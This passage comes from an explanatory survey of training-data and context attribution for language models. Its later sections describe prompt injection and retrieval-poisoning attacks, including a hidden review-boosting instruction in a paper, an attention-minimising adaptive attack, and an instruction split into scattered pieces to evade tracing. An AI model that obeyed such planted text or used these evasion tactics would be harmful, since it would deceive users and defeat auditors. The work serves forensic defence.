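One reason may be that the pair term covers only examples in the same batch, and two copies of a document in a huge collection rarely appear in the same one. If they appear in different batches, the later copy may get less credit because the model has already learned from the earlier one. Each step also starts from the weights that the full dataset produced, so a score doesn't predict how the model would have turned out if the example had been left out from the start.

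The validation example also has to exist before training starts, which is a problem for auditors because harmful answers are usually discovered afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the scores.

### The version for Adam

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for every weight using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, replace the example's gradient with the direction in which Adam would move the weights:

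φ(z) ≈ −η × g(val) · m/(√v + c)

Here m is the running average of the gradients, v is the running average of their squares, and c is a small constant. The square root rules out the shortcut with two dot products, so Ding and colleagues approximate it with a straight line. Training GPT-2 with this method ran at 95% of the normal speed.

In one test, Ding and colleagues compared the scores with the actual change in loss after a single Adam step. The correlation was 0.999 for their version and 0.84 for the version that assumes plain gradient descent. They also estimated Data Shapley values by retraining models with each optimizer, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement could be noise, since such estimates vary between runs. Still, an auditor should check which optimizer trained the model before relying on an in-run score.

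The Adam version has no Hessian term, so it gives each of two identical examples in a batch full first-order credit. The second-order version corrects this error.

### What an auditor needs

All these methods require more access than removing text from a prompt does. The table also includes in-context Shapley, a substitute that scores training records by placing them in a prompt.

| Method | Access to the model | Access to training data | Access to the training run |
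|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, with or without a correction | final weights | the candidates, and a sample for the Hessian | none |
| In-Run Data Shapley | weights at every step | every batch | full, or saved copies of the model |
| In-context Shapley | log-probabilities of supplied text | only the records under audit | none |

An outside auditor is unlikely to have a commercial model's training data, so the developer would have to compute the first two kinds of score. The auditor could then check a few results by asking the developer to retrain a smaller model without the highest-scoring examples.

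### Training without the data in question

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training data a behaviour came from. They trained pairs of models similar to GPT-2, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that show a certain property. The property was either a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself"), or a fact linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked as most influential had the property.

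The sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct version of the test sentence minus their influence on the wrong version. The success rate varied widely by property. With the best of three approximations and the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten had the property for sentences like "There are few cars", compared with at most 51% for two other patterns and at most 30% for "himself" and "herself". For facts, the success rate was at most 35% in a mixed collection and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25, a standard search formula that only compares words, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence function on one other pattern.

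Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine words. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Such sentences may well have contributed, so the percentages above are not error rates. Still, an auditor cannot expect the top results to state the fact in question.

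Removing the sentences also lowered accuracy on facts less than one might expect. In the mixed collection, it fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for facts with enough support in the text. Other sentences apparently supported many of the same answers.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. Their largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, and they ranked a sample of about five million sentences. They used the standard influence formula and did not test Heo and colleagues' pair term, so it is still unknown whether that term would help with redundant facts.

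### Form over content

Some methods skip the inverse Hessian and compare gradients directly. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one should also lower the loss on the other. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) investigated what this similarity measures. They took questions from five benchmarks, including mathematics, general knowledge and computer code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats. Some formats asked for true or false, some for one of four options, and one for structured data.

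Gradient similarity depended more on the format of the questions than on their subject. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between different subjects in a similar format and near 0 between the same questions in different kinds of format, where 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction. The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

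Kim and colleagues also examined data that LESS, a popular selection method, had chosen for three benchmarks. For a benchmark with lettered options, LESS chose examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would suggest. Practice with a format can improve a model's benchmark score, so this selection may be reasonable. It becomes a problem when an auditor takes an example's high influence score as evidence that the example taught the model the content of its answer.

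The experiment covers question-answering examples used in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and measures gradient similarity without a Hessian. Influence functions on ordinary text may behave differently. Sindlinger and colleagues' subtraction may help, because two versions of an answer usually share a format, so the format's effect should largely cancel. For reflexive pronouns, their method found the relevant sentences only with this subtraction.

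### Testing training records in the prompt

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audit training data without gradients. They place one training record in the prompt as a worked example and measure how much it changes the log-probability of another record's answer. For example, if a record pairs a question about medication with an unsafe answer that the dataset marks as good, placing that record in the prompt should make the safe answers to similar questions less likely.

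For each record, the program finds the 15 others with the most similar questions and tests them one at a time, which takes 16 model calls. These single-text scores miss interactions between examples. On 200 records, Song and colleagues compared the scores with Shapley values estimated from prompts with several examples, and the average rank correlation was 0.66. Shapley estimates from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so 0.66 is close to the highest that could be expected.

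Researchers applied the method to HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Scoring the dataset took 9.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with a projected 100 hours for a gradient method and at least 2,600 for Data Shapley with retraining. The method flagged the 5% of records whose answers were affected most unusually by their neighbours. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human label wrong in 32.4% of the flagged records and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones.

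The judge was a language model, and no one relabelled the data by hand. On a separate set of test records, three such judges all agreed on only 48% of pairs. Some evidence does not depend on a judge. Early in training, 49 to 52% of the records with extreme scores pulled against the direction the model was moving, compared with 37% of clean records. Correcting the labels and retraining raised accuracy from 68.45% to 68.96%, or about 44 more correct answers out of 8,535, with a single run for each version of the data.

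The method is useful for finding bad records before training, but it cannot trace an answer to its source. A document that states the answer will make that answer more likely when placed in the prompt, even if the model never saw the document in training.

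## How attributions are tested and what the tests show

Attribution methods often give different scores for the same answer, and there is no list of true causes to check them against. Researchers therefore test indirectly whether the scores predict what the model does when random parts of the input are missing, whether deleting the top-ranked parts changes the answer, whether the scores agree with human judgement, or whether a method finds a cause that the researchers planted. A method can do well on one test and not on another. HETA, for example, had a fivefold lead on one metric but almost none when its developers deleted tokens in order of their scores.

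### Four kinds of test

To test predictions under random removal, a researcher draws random subsets of the parts, runs the model on each, and compares the results with what the scores predict. The tests of SPEX used R², which depends on how close the predictions are to the results. A common alternative, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), depends only on whether the predictions rank the subsets correctly. If a surrogate predicts perfectly, doubling all its scores leaves the LDS at 1 but lowers R² from 1 to zero or less. For both measures, researchers usually keep each part with a probability of one half, so most of the tested prompts lack about half of their text. A high R² or LDS on these prompts doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for the full prompt with one document missing, which is the case an auditor usually cares about.

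Deleting the top-ranked parts comes closer to that case. The usual measure, Drop@k, is how much deleting the k highest-scoring parts lowers the answer's log-probability. Redundant parts can make a reasonable ranking look bad. For the three texts about height, the Shapley value ranks text C first, but the model still gives the answer without C, so Drop@1 is zero. Deleting both C and A removes the answer. Drop@k also doesn't test the size of the scores or the ranking below the top k.

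Each test favours methods that work the way it does. Trinh and colleagues ran four methods on three language models and five datasets. ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, had the highest LDS in all 15 cases. AttriBoT, which estimates leave-one-out scores, had the highest Drop@1 in 12. Exact leave-one-out scores would always have the highest Drop@1, because their top-ranked part is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the log-probability most. The three exceptions must therefore come from AttriBoT's approximations or from a difference in how the researchers computed the numbers.

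Human labels show which text supports an answer, which may not be the text that caused the model to give it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage from the documentation of pandas, a Python library, which states that the command df.append() works in version 1. Suppose a model asked about this answers correctly with a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.94 without it, because it learned the fact in training. A human annotator would mark the passage as the evidence. A method that gives the passage all the credit would match that label perfectly, even though deleting the passage barely affects the answer. A leave-one-out score close to zero would describe the model correctly but disagree with the label. Human labels therefore suit tests of corroborative attribution better than tests of contributive attribution, which is the kind an audit needs.

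A researcher plants a cause by adding a text to the prompt and confirming that the output changes. A good method should then rank the added text near the top. Without that confirmation, the researcher is only assuming what the text does. Horovicz and Goldshmidt, for example, tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words and assumed that these words would have little effect. Planted causes are easier to find than most natural ones, since researchers usually plant one conspicuous text, often an attack. A method that finds it may still miss an effect that several ordinary documents share.

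### When the model already knows the answer

The pandas example raises the question of what happens to attribution scores when a model learns the content of its documents. Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The training worked: without any passages in the prompt, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

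Trinh and colleagues then built 1,987 prompts, each with a question and six passages relevant to it. Three passages came from the texts used for fine-tuning and three from texts the models had not seen in fine-tuning. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose the most relevant candidates and joined them into one continuous document. They scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and a version of TracLLM that combines leave-one-out and single-text scores.

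Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. The researchers compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33, so in the worst cases the rankings agreed barely more than random orders would. The scores also shifted downwards for the three methods that use the answer's probability. TokenShapley's scores shifted only slightly, because it compares hidden states and never removes text.

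Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. This is debatable for an audit. If the fine-tuned model gives the same answer without the passage, the passage no longer makes a difference, and its score should fall. But the experiment does show that a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. An auditor can get some idea of which is true by running the model with no documents. If the answer is still likely, low scores for the documents are to be expected.

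Another test used the scores to tell the two groups of passages apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. However, this test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages. The model therefore needed neither group, and an accurate removal score could be near zero for all six passages. The result confirms that removal scores don't show where the model learned something, a task they weren't designed for.

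In the same study, keeping only the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest preserved the whole accuracy gain that the original Qwen3 32B got from all six. Deleting those three lost only 44% of the gain, since the remaining passages could often replace them. An auditor who suspects redundancy should therefore run both tests.

### SHAP scores and direct intervention

Researchers who have a model's weights can also change its internal activity and observe the effect on the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP scores with the results of such interventions. It studies features inside a model, not text in a prompt, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate context attribution is. But it is relevant to both fields, because researchers in each tend to trust a score when several methods agree on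 it.

Xie and Al-Moubayed studied GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activity in one of the model's layers into 32,768 features. Most features are zero for any given text, and ideally each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They then scored each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies a feature's gradient by its distance from the average.

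Real effects were measured by strengthening one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recording how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations for the neural probe, based on 116 features.

| Scores from | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement with the size of the effect | Agreement with its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | – | 0.28 | −0.16 |
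| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times distance | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 with measured effects remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.80 with each other. With the linear probe, all three methods are mathematically identical, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction. The probe's raw weights, which need no attribution method, predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

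The methods agree partly because they all explain the same probe. A feature may help that probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 does not use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The SHAP scores could then be correct for the probe but wrong for GPT-2, and the experiment can't distinguish this from an error in SHAP itself. The study also covers only one layer of one small, old model.

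Averaging the scores over many sentences had mixed results. In each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time. For the neural probe, SHAP scores computed for the individual sentence correlated at 0.09 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.44 for averaged scores. The averaged scores correlated more strongly with the size of the effect, at 0.37 compared with 0.08. Averaged scores may therefore help to find features that matter but mislead about what those features do in a particular sentence.

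Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with planted causes. In some sentences they added a short clause with an emotional word, and in others they deleted the only emotional word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. Given one feature that an addition had changed and one that it had not, SHAP scored the changed feature higher 79% of the time. For deletions, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a test of additions alone would have overstated SHAP's accuracy. They suggest that a deletion may change many features slightly, so that no single change is large enough to detect.

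### What a score cannot reveal about a model

Two theoretical results show that even exact scores can mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

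A case with one input shows the problem. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance of approval from income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness leaves only one possible score, which is the model's output at the applicant's income minus its output at zero. Consider an applicant who earns $50,000 and two possible models:

- In one model, the chance of approval rises by one percentage point for every $1,000, from 0 to 50% at the applicant's income and beyond.
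- In the other, it rises to 80% at an income of $20,000 and then falls by one point for every $1,000, which also gives 50% at $50,000.

Income gets a score of 0.5 in both models, but a raise would help the applicant under one model and hurt him under the other. He can't tell from the score which model the bank uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two kinds of behaviour near the input. For any rule that infers the behaviour from the score, there are models for which the rule does no better than guessing. The proof requires an input that can vary gradually, or at least take more than a few values. It also requires a baseline that extends beyond the region in question, and a class of models flexible enough to behave one way inside that region and another way outside it. Neural networks are usually flexible enough. The theorem does not apply directly to a document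 that is either in the prompt or not, because such an input has only two values. Still, a similar ambiguity appeared with the texts about height, where the Shapley value was 2/3 both for a text the model could do without and for one it needed.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might still work for typical models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

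*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, by Huang and Marques-Silva, proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. The proof applies to exact Shapley values for yes-or-no functions whose inputs are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. It defines the value of a subset of features as the function's average output over all inputs that match the explained input on those features.

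Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a smaller example with numerical outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, feature 2 makes no difference. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 1.25 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, for a Shapley value of 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 or 0, for a Shapley value of 0.25. The feature that guarantees the output gets no credit, and the irrelevant one gets all of it. (The paper ignores changes in output of up to 0.5, which would make 1.5 count as equal to 1. The example works with any smaller tolerance.)

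The same reversal can occur when an investigator deletes documents instead of averaging over possible values. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0 without documents, 1 with document Y alone, and 0.75 with document X, whether or not Y is also present. X gets a Shapley value of 0.25 and Y gets 0.5, even though deleting Y from the full prompt does not change the probability. These values correctly rank Y as the stronger source on its own, but they would mislead an auditor who is choosing which document to delete to prevent the answer.

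### Three replies

One reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. Létoffé and colleagues give a subset the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In their example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They prove that under this function a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same function and attributes the earlier flaws solely to the old value function.

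The new scores can be harder to compute, because checking a guarantee means considering every value of the other features. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary scores are easy to compute. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also found that SHAP scores were faster to compute than the other replacement scores it tested. For a prompt with ten documents, however, an investigator can check every guarantee about deletions with the same 1,024 model calls that exact Shapley values require.

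Létoffé and colleagues also tried a value function that takes less computation, the share of possible inputs that leave the output unchanged. On six small decision trees, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, while a version modified to use this value function never did. The modified version doesn't guarantee this, though, and for yes-or-no classifiers it can have the same problem as the original.

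A second reply is to use the score only to answer questions for which it is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change matters, and that common methods describe linear models correctly. An auditor also has to decide whether the question is about the model or about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, SHAP and Integrated Gradients for crediting variables that have no statistical association with what the model is meant to predict. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, a second records only that noise, and the model recovers the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second reading carries no information about the signal by itself, but the model uses it, so an audit of the model should credit it.

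Answering questions about combinations of features requires scoring groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed.

The third reply is to skip the attribution score and test the claim directly on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version that changes an input at random many times and checks whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula shows that five random tries are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. For ten pixels that may act together, they put the number of tries at roughly 20,000. Testing is easier with prompts, because deleting one named document is a single change, and the test needs repeating only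 because the model's answers vary randomly.

### Checking a claim about one document

Suppose an attribution method names one document as the reason that a medical assistant recommended a dose of 50 mg. An auditor can check this as follows:

1. Decide in advance what counts as the same answer, for instance any answer that recommends 50 mg.
2. Generate 20 answers from the full prompt and count how many meet this definition.
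3. Delete the named document, or change the dose in it, and generate 20 more.
4. Put the document back, delete another document of similar length chosen at random, and generate 20 answers. Repeat this with 18 other documents.

If the dose appears in 18 of 20 answers with the full prompt, in 3 without the named document, and in at least 16 after each random deletion, the claim has strong support. If random deletions also reduce the count to about 3, the answer is sensitive to deletions in general and the named document has no special role. With 19 random deletions, a document that the method had picked at random would have the largest effect only one time in 20.

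The check uses twenty answers per version because five are too few. If the dose appeared in all five answers with the document and in two of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. The full check takes 420 model calls, twenty for each of the 21 versions of the prompt. An auditor who can read the probability of a fixed answer needs only one call per version.

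Editing the document can be more informative than deleting it. If the auditor changes 50 mg to 40 mg and the answer changes to 40 mg, the model evidently takes the dose from that document, and missing text or altered formatting can't explain the result. But a model that can give the correct dose from memory might not have used the original sentence, even if it follows an edited one that contradicts it. The auditor should therefore also run the prompt without any documents to see how often the model gives the original dose.

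If deleting the document doesn't change the answer, the document may still have contributed, because another text may contain the same information. The auditor can then delete all texts that mention the dose, or keep the named document and delete the others.

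## Finding the text behind an attack or a false answer

An auditor can check a claim about one document with a few hundred model calls, but someone has to identify the document first. When a system gives a harmful or false answer, the auditor may have 200 texts and not know which to check, and an attacker may have planted some of them.

Attackers plant text in two main ways. In a prompt injection, the text contains an instruction, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. In a knowledge corruption attack, the text contains a false statement, which the attacker puts where the system's search will find it. Filters are meant to block such text before the model reads it. Tracing begins after a user or fact-checker notices a bad answer.

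Text can cause a false answer even if nobody wrote it as an attack. The Reddit joke that apparently led Google's AI Overviews to recommend glue in pizza sauce was 11 years old, according to Fortune (2024). The Daily Dot notes that a comment that old could not have been an attempt to fool an AI system. Wang and colleagues later collected 303 comments from the Reddit thread, and their method, TracLLM, identified the joke as the comment most responsible for Google's answer. However, they used Llama-3.1-8B in place of Google's Gemini. The answer also repeats the comment's quantity of glue, so a simple comparison of words might have found the joke too.

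The cause of the advice also changed. 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews had begun to draw on news articles about the mistake and was still recommending glue. Deleting the Reddit comment would not have prevented those later answers. An investigator therefore needs a record of the text the model received for the particular answer. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) have the operator log the question, the answer, each document's identity, where the system split it into passages, and the exact text in the prompt.

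### How TracLLM narrows the search

TracLLM looks for the K texts that contributed most to an answer, where the investigator chooses K. It scores groups of texts first and looks inside only the promising ones:

1. Divide the texts into two equal groups, and keep halving the groups until there are more than K.
2. Estimate each group's Shapley value, treating the whole group as one part. The value function is the probability of the original answer.
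3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Halve every remaining group that contains more than one text, and go back to step 2. Stop when the K remaining groups contain one text each.

With 200 texts and K = 5, the first step produces two groups, then four, then eight. The search then takes up to six rounds of scoring:

| Round | Texts still in the search | Groups | Texts per group |
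|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 125 | 10 | 12 or 13 |
| 3 | 60 to 65 | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| 4 | 30 to 35 | 10 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 15 to 20 | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 1 |

If each of the five groups that survive round 5 contains a single text, the sixth round is unnecessary. Doubling the number of texts adds only about one round.

Wang and colleagues use 20 random orders in each round, so the whole search takes about 1,000 model calls. Sampling 20 orders of the 200 individual texts would take about 4,000 calls. The prompts also get shorter each round, so the model processes about a tenth as much retrieved text in total.

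Scoring groups by Shapley value keeps texts that work only together. If texts A and B from the height example are in different groups and no other text supports the answer, each group completes the inference when it joins after the other. This happens in half of the possible orders, so both groups score 1/2 and are kept.

### Why the scores are no longer Shapley values

TracLLM changes the Shapley value in two ways to make weak signals easier to find. First, it averages only the largest 20% of a group's marginal contributions, or the largest four when there are 20 orders. The reasoning is that a text such as A contributes nothing in most orders, so averaging over all of them dilutes its contributions in the few orders that reveal its role.

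For the three texts about height, A adds 1 in one sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest. Over many orders, the average of the top fifth of its contributions is therefore (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6, compared with a Shapley value of 1/6. Text B also gets 5/6, and C gets 1. These scores add up to 2.67, although the whole answer is worth 1, so they violate efficiency and can't be read as shares of the credit.

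TracLLM's second change is to run the search separately with single-text scores, leave-one-out scores and the modified Shapley values, and give each text the highest of its three scores. It doubles the leave-one-out scores before comparing them, because removing one text at a time tends to produce small scores. A text whose removal prevents the answer can then score 2, twice the value of the whole answer.

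These changes suit a search, in which missing a cause is worse than reporting an extra text. However, they stop random effects from cancelling out. Suppose an irrelevant text raises the answer's probability by 0.05 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.05 in the other half. Its Shapley value is 0, but the average of the top fifth of its effects is 0.05. The first change usually improved accuracy only slightly. In one test with five planted documents, it raised the share of them that the Shapley search found from 78% to 90%.

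### What TracLLM found

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on six datasets, with 13 attacks and six models. For three datasets, they inserted a malicious instruction into documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. For the other three, they added false documents to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and a search retrieved 50 texts for each question. By default, they planted five texts, set K = 5 and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

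TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, one of the three databases, and 80% and 79% on the other two. In a test with three planted texts per question, the researchers deleted the five texts TracLLM reported and ran the model again. On Natural Questions, the share of answers containing the attacker's false claim fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% measured without any attack. Across the 13 attacks, TracLLM found at least 83% of the planted texts, and the attacker succeeded in at most 8% of cases after the five reported texts were deleted.

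TracLLM's results are less impressive when compared with simpler methods. In the standard setting, where any one planted text was usually enough, the single-text score found 87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions in 1.8 seconds, while TracLLM found 89% in 144 seconds. When there was only one planted document, TracLLM found 92%, compared with 78% for the single-text score. When two planted texts worked only as a pair, TracLLM found 95% of them in the test with instructions and 91% in the test with false documents, far more than the single-text score.

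For most answers, an investigator could start by deleting the texts found with the single-text score. The longer search is worthwhile if the answer remains, or if no text produces it alone.

Ordinary Shapley sampling was about as accurate as TracLLM when it used 20 orders, so TracLLM's grouped search mainly saves time. For documents of about 11,200 words, the grouped search reduced the time from 1,876 to 404 seconds. The saving grows with length. For a document of 40,000 words, Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM, though Wang and colleagues measured this on a single example.

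Independent evidence for TracLLM is weaker. Trinh and colleagues tested a version without the Shapley search on passages that nobody had planted. Deleting the passage it ranked highest removed 75% of the gain Llama 3 8B got from the context, but deleting its top two removed only 38%. Deleting more evidence would normally remove more of the gain, so TracLLM's lead over the other methods in that test may be partly noise.

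### Reading attention instead of removing text

Several of the same researchers have since developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which uses the attention weights that a model computes anyway. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly one token draws on an earlier one. AttnTrace scores a text using the attention from the answer's tokens to the text's tokens, averaged over all the model's layers.

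Averaging attention over the whole text works poorly because attention concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens in each text that receive the most attention.

A second problem is that redundant texts split attention among themselves. In each part of the model that computes attention, the weights an answer token gives to all earlier tokens add up to 1. If ten planted texts each contain one equally relevant token, none of those tokens can receive more than 1/10. AttnTrace reduces this dilution by drawing a random 40% of the texts, scoring them, and repeating this 30 times. On average, each sample contains four of the ten planted texts, so the limit rises to about 1/4. AttnTrace then averages the scores over all samples.

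The 30 samples need 30 model calls on shortened prompts, and the calls can run in parallel. The next table also includes RAGOrigin, a method for retrieved documents that another group introduced in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025). It narrows the database to a few dozen candidates and scores each one separately. The table's percentages are the share of reported texts that the researchers had planted.

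| Method | Instructions in long documents (MuSiQue) | Time | False documents (Natural Questions) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-text score | 94% | 4.2 s | 87% | 1.8 s |
| Shapley value, 20 orders | 95% | 1,876 s | 89% | 304 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 s | 96% | 8.5 s |
| RAGOrigin | 99% | 9.2 s | 99% | 3.7 s |

AttnTrace was about 17 to 19 times faster than TracLLM in these two tests and somewhat more accurate. It also found planted pairs at least as often (98% for instructions and 99% for documents). These comparisons come from AttnTrace's developers, although the RAGOrigin result does not favour their method.

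AttnTrace needs attention weights, which vendors of closed models don't provide. For those models, AttnTrace feeds the prompt and answer to Llama-3.1-8B and uses that model's attention weights instead. This method found 92% of the planted instructions and 97% of the planted documents behind answers from GPT-5. Deleting the reported texts lowered the instructions' success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to 0. TracLLM can work with a closed model directly by comparing the wording of new answers with that of the original, though this takes many more calls to the closed model.

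Attention from a substitute model can locate a suspicious passage without showing that it affected the original model. AttnTrace used this method on a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a favourable review. GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting the paper, and AttnTrace ranked the passage with the instruction first in the 18,350-word paper, in 36 seconds. The researchers did not report a review of the paper without that passage, and the model might have recommended acceptance anyway. To check, an editor would need to delete the passage and ask for several new reviews.

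### A guarantee and its assumptions

Removal also offers some protection against an attacker who knows about the tracing. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text in two cases, provided K is at least the number of such texts. The answer must appear either exactly when all the texts in some group are present, or exactly when at least one of them is.

The proof goes through the search round by round. A group without any responsible text never changes whether the answer appears, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with at least one responsible text does change this in some order of adding the groups, so its value is positive. There can't be more of these groups than responsible texts, so they all fit among the K that survive. The search therefore can't miss a planted text that causes the answer.

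The proof requires exact Shapley values, but TracLLM estimates them from 20 random orders. This matters little in the cases the proof covers. For example, if five groups are all necessary, each makes a difference only when it comes last of the five, and a given group has about a 1% chance of never coming last in 20 orders.

The restriction to two patterns matters more. In the height example, the answer appears with C or with both A and B, which fits neither pattern. Suppose the first round puts A in one group and B and C in another. The second group produces the answer by itself and A alone does not, so A scores zero whether it is added first or second. If the search discards A, B can no longer combine with it to produce the answer, so B scores zero in the next round. TracLLM may end up with C as the only text with a nonzero score, although the model can still give the answer from A and B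 without C.

Repeating the search reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the reported texts, checking whether the answer persists, and searching again until it changes. They designed this for attackers who plant more than K texts. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, the procedure took 2.11 runs on average and cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. In the height example, deleting C would leave A and B as the only source of the answer, and a second search would find both.

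Deleting a text from the database can require another round too, because the search engine replaces it with another in its results. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which repeatedly retrieves and checks texts until it finds no more planted ones among the top results.

### Attackers who adapt

The 13 attacks on TracLLM already existed and were not designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues rely on the guarantee to handle attackers who adapt, but it doesn't cover mixed causes like the one above.

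The AttnTrace paper tested an attacker who knew the method and had full access to the model. A program adjusted the wording of a planted text to produce the false answer while drawing as little attention as possible. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every attack that produced the false answer. But each prompt had only one planted text and ten harmless ones, and the program minimised the average attention over all the planted text's tokens. AttnTrace's score uses only the five highest attention values, so the attack did not target that score. One reasonable attempt to evade tracing failed, but a better one might succeed. Attackers can also learn from repeated attempts, and *AttriGuard* (2026) allowed up to 500 per case when evaluating a defence for agents.

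Spreading the cause over several texts was more effective. In another test, the developers split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a long document. They had to leave out the user's own instruction, because current models otherwise tended to resist this attack. When AttnTrace reported five texts, they included 77 to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. When it reported ten, they included 88 to 98%, but more than half of the reported texts were harmless. RAGOrigin found only 28 to 37% of the pieces and RAGForensics at most 13%, because both judge each text separately. The fastest method in the table is therefore a poor choice against an attacker who splits up an instruction.

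### Harmless texts with high scores

A method that always reports K texts will include harmless ones whenever fewer than K are responsible. With one planted document and K = 5, 18% of the texts TracLLM reported were planted, close to the maximum possible 20%. RAGOrigin avoids a fixed number by using the scores in each case to set a threshold. An investigator using TracLLM can test the reported texts by deleting them one at a time and in combination, which takes at most 32 versions of the prompt when K is 5.

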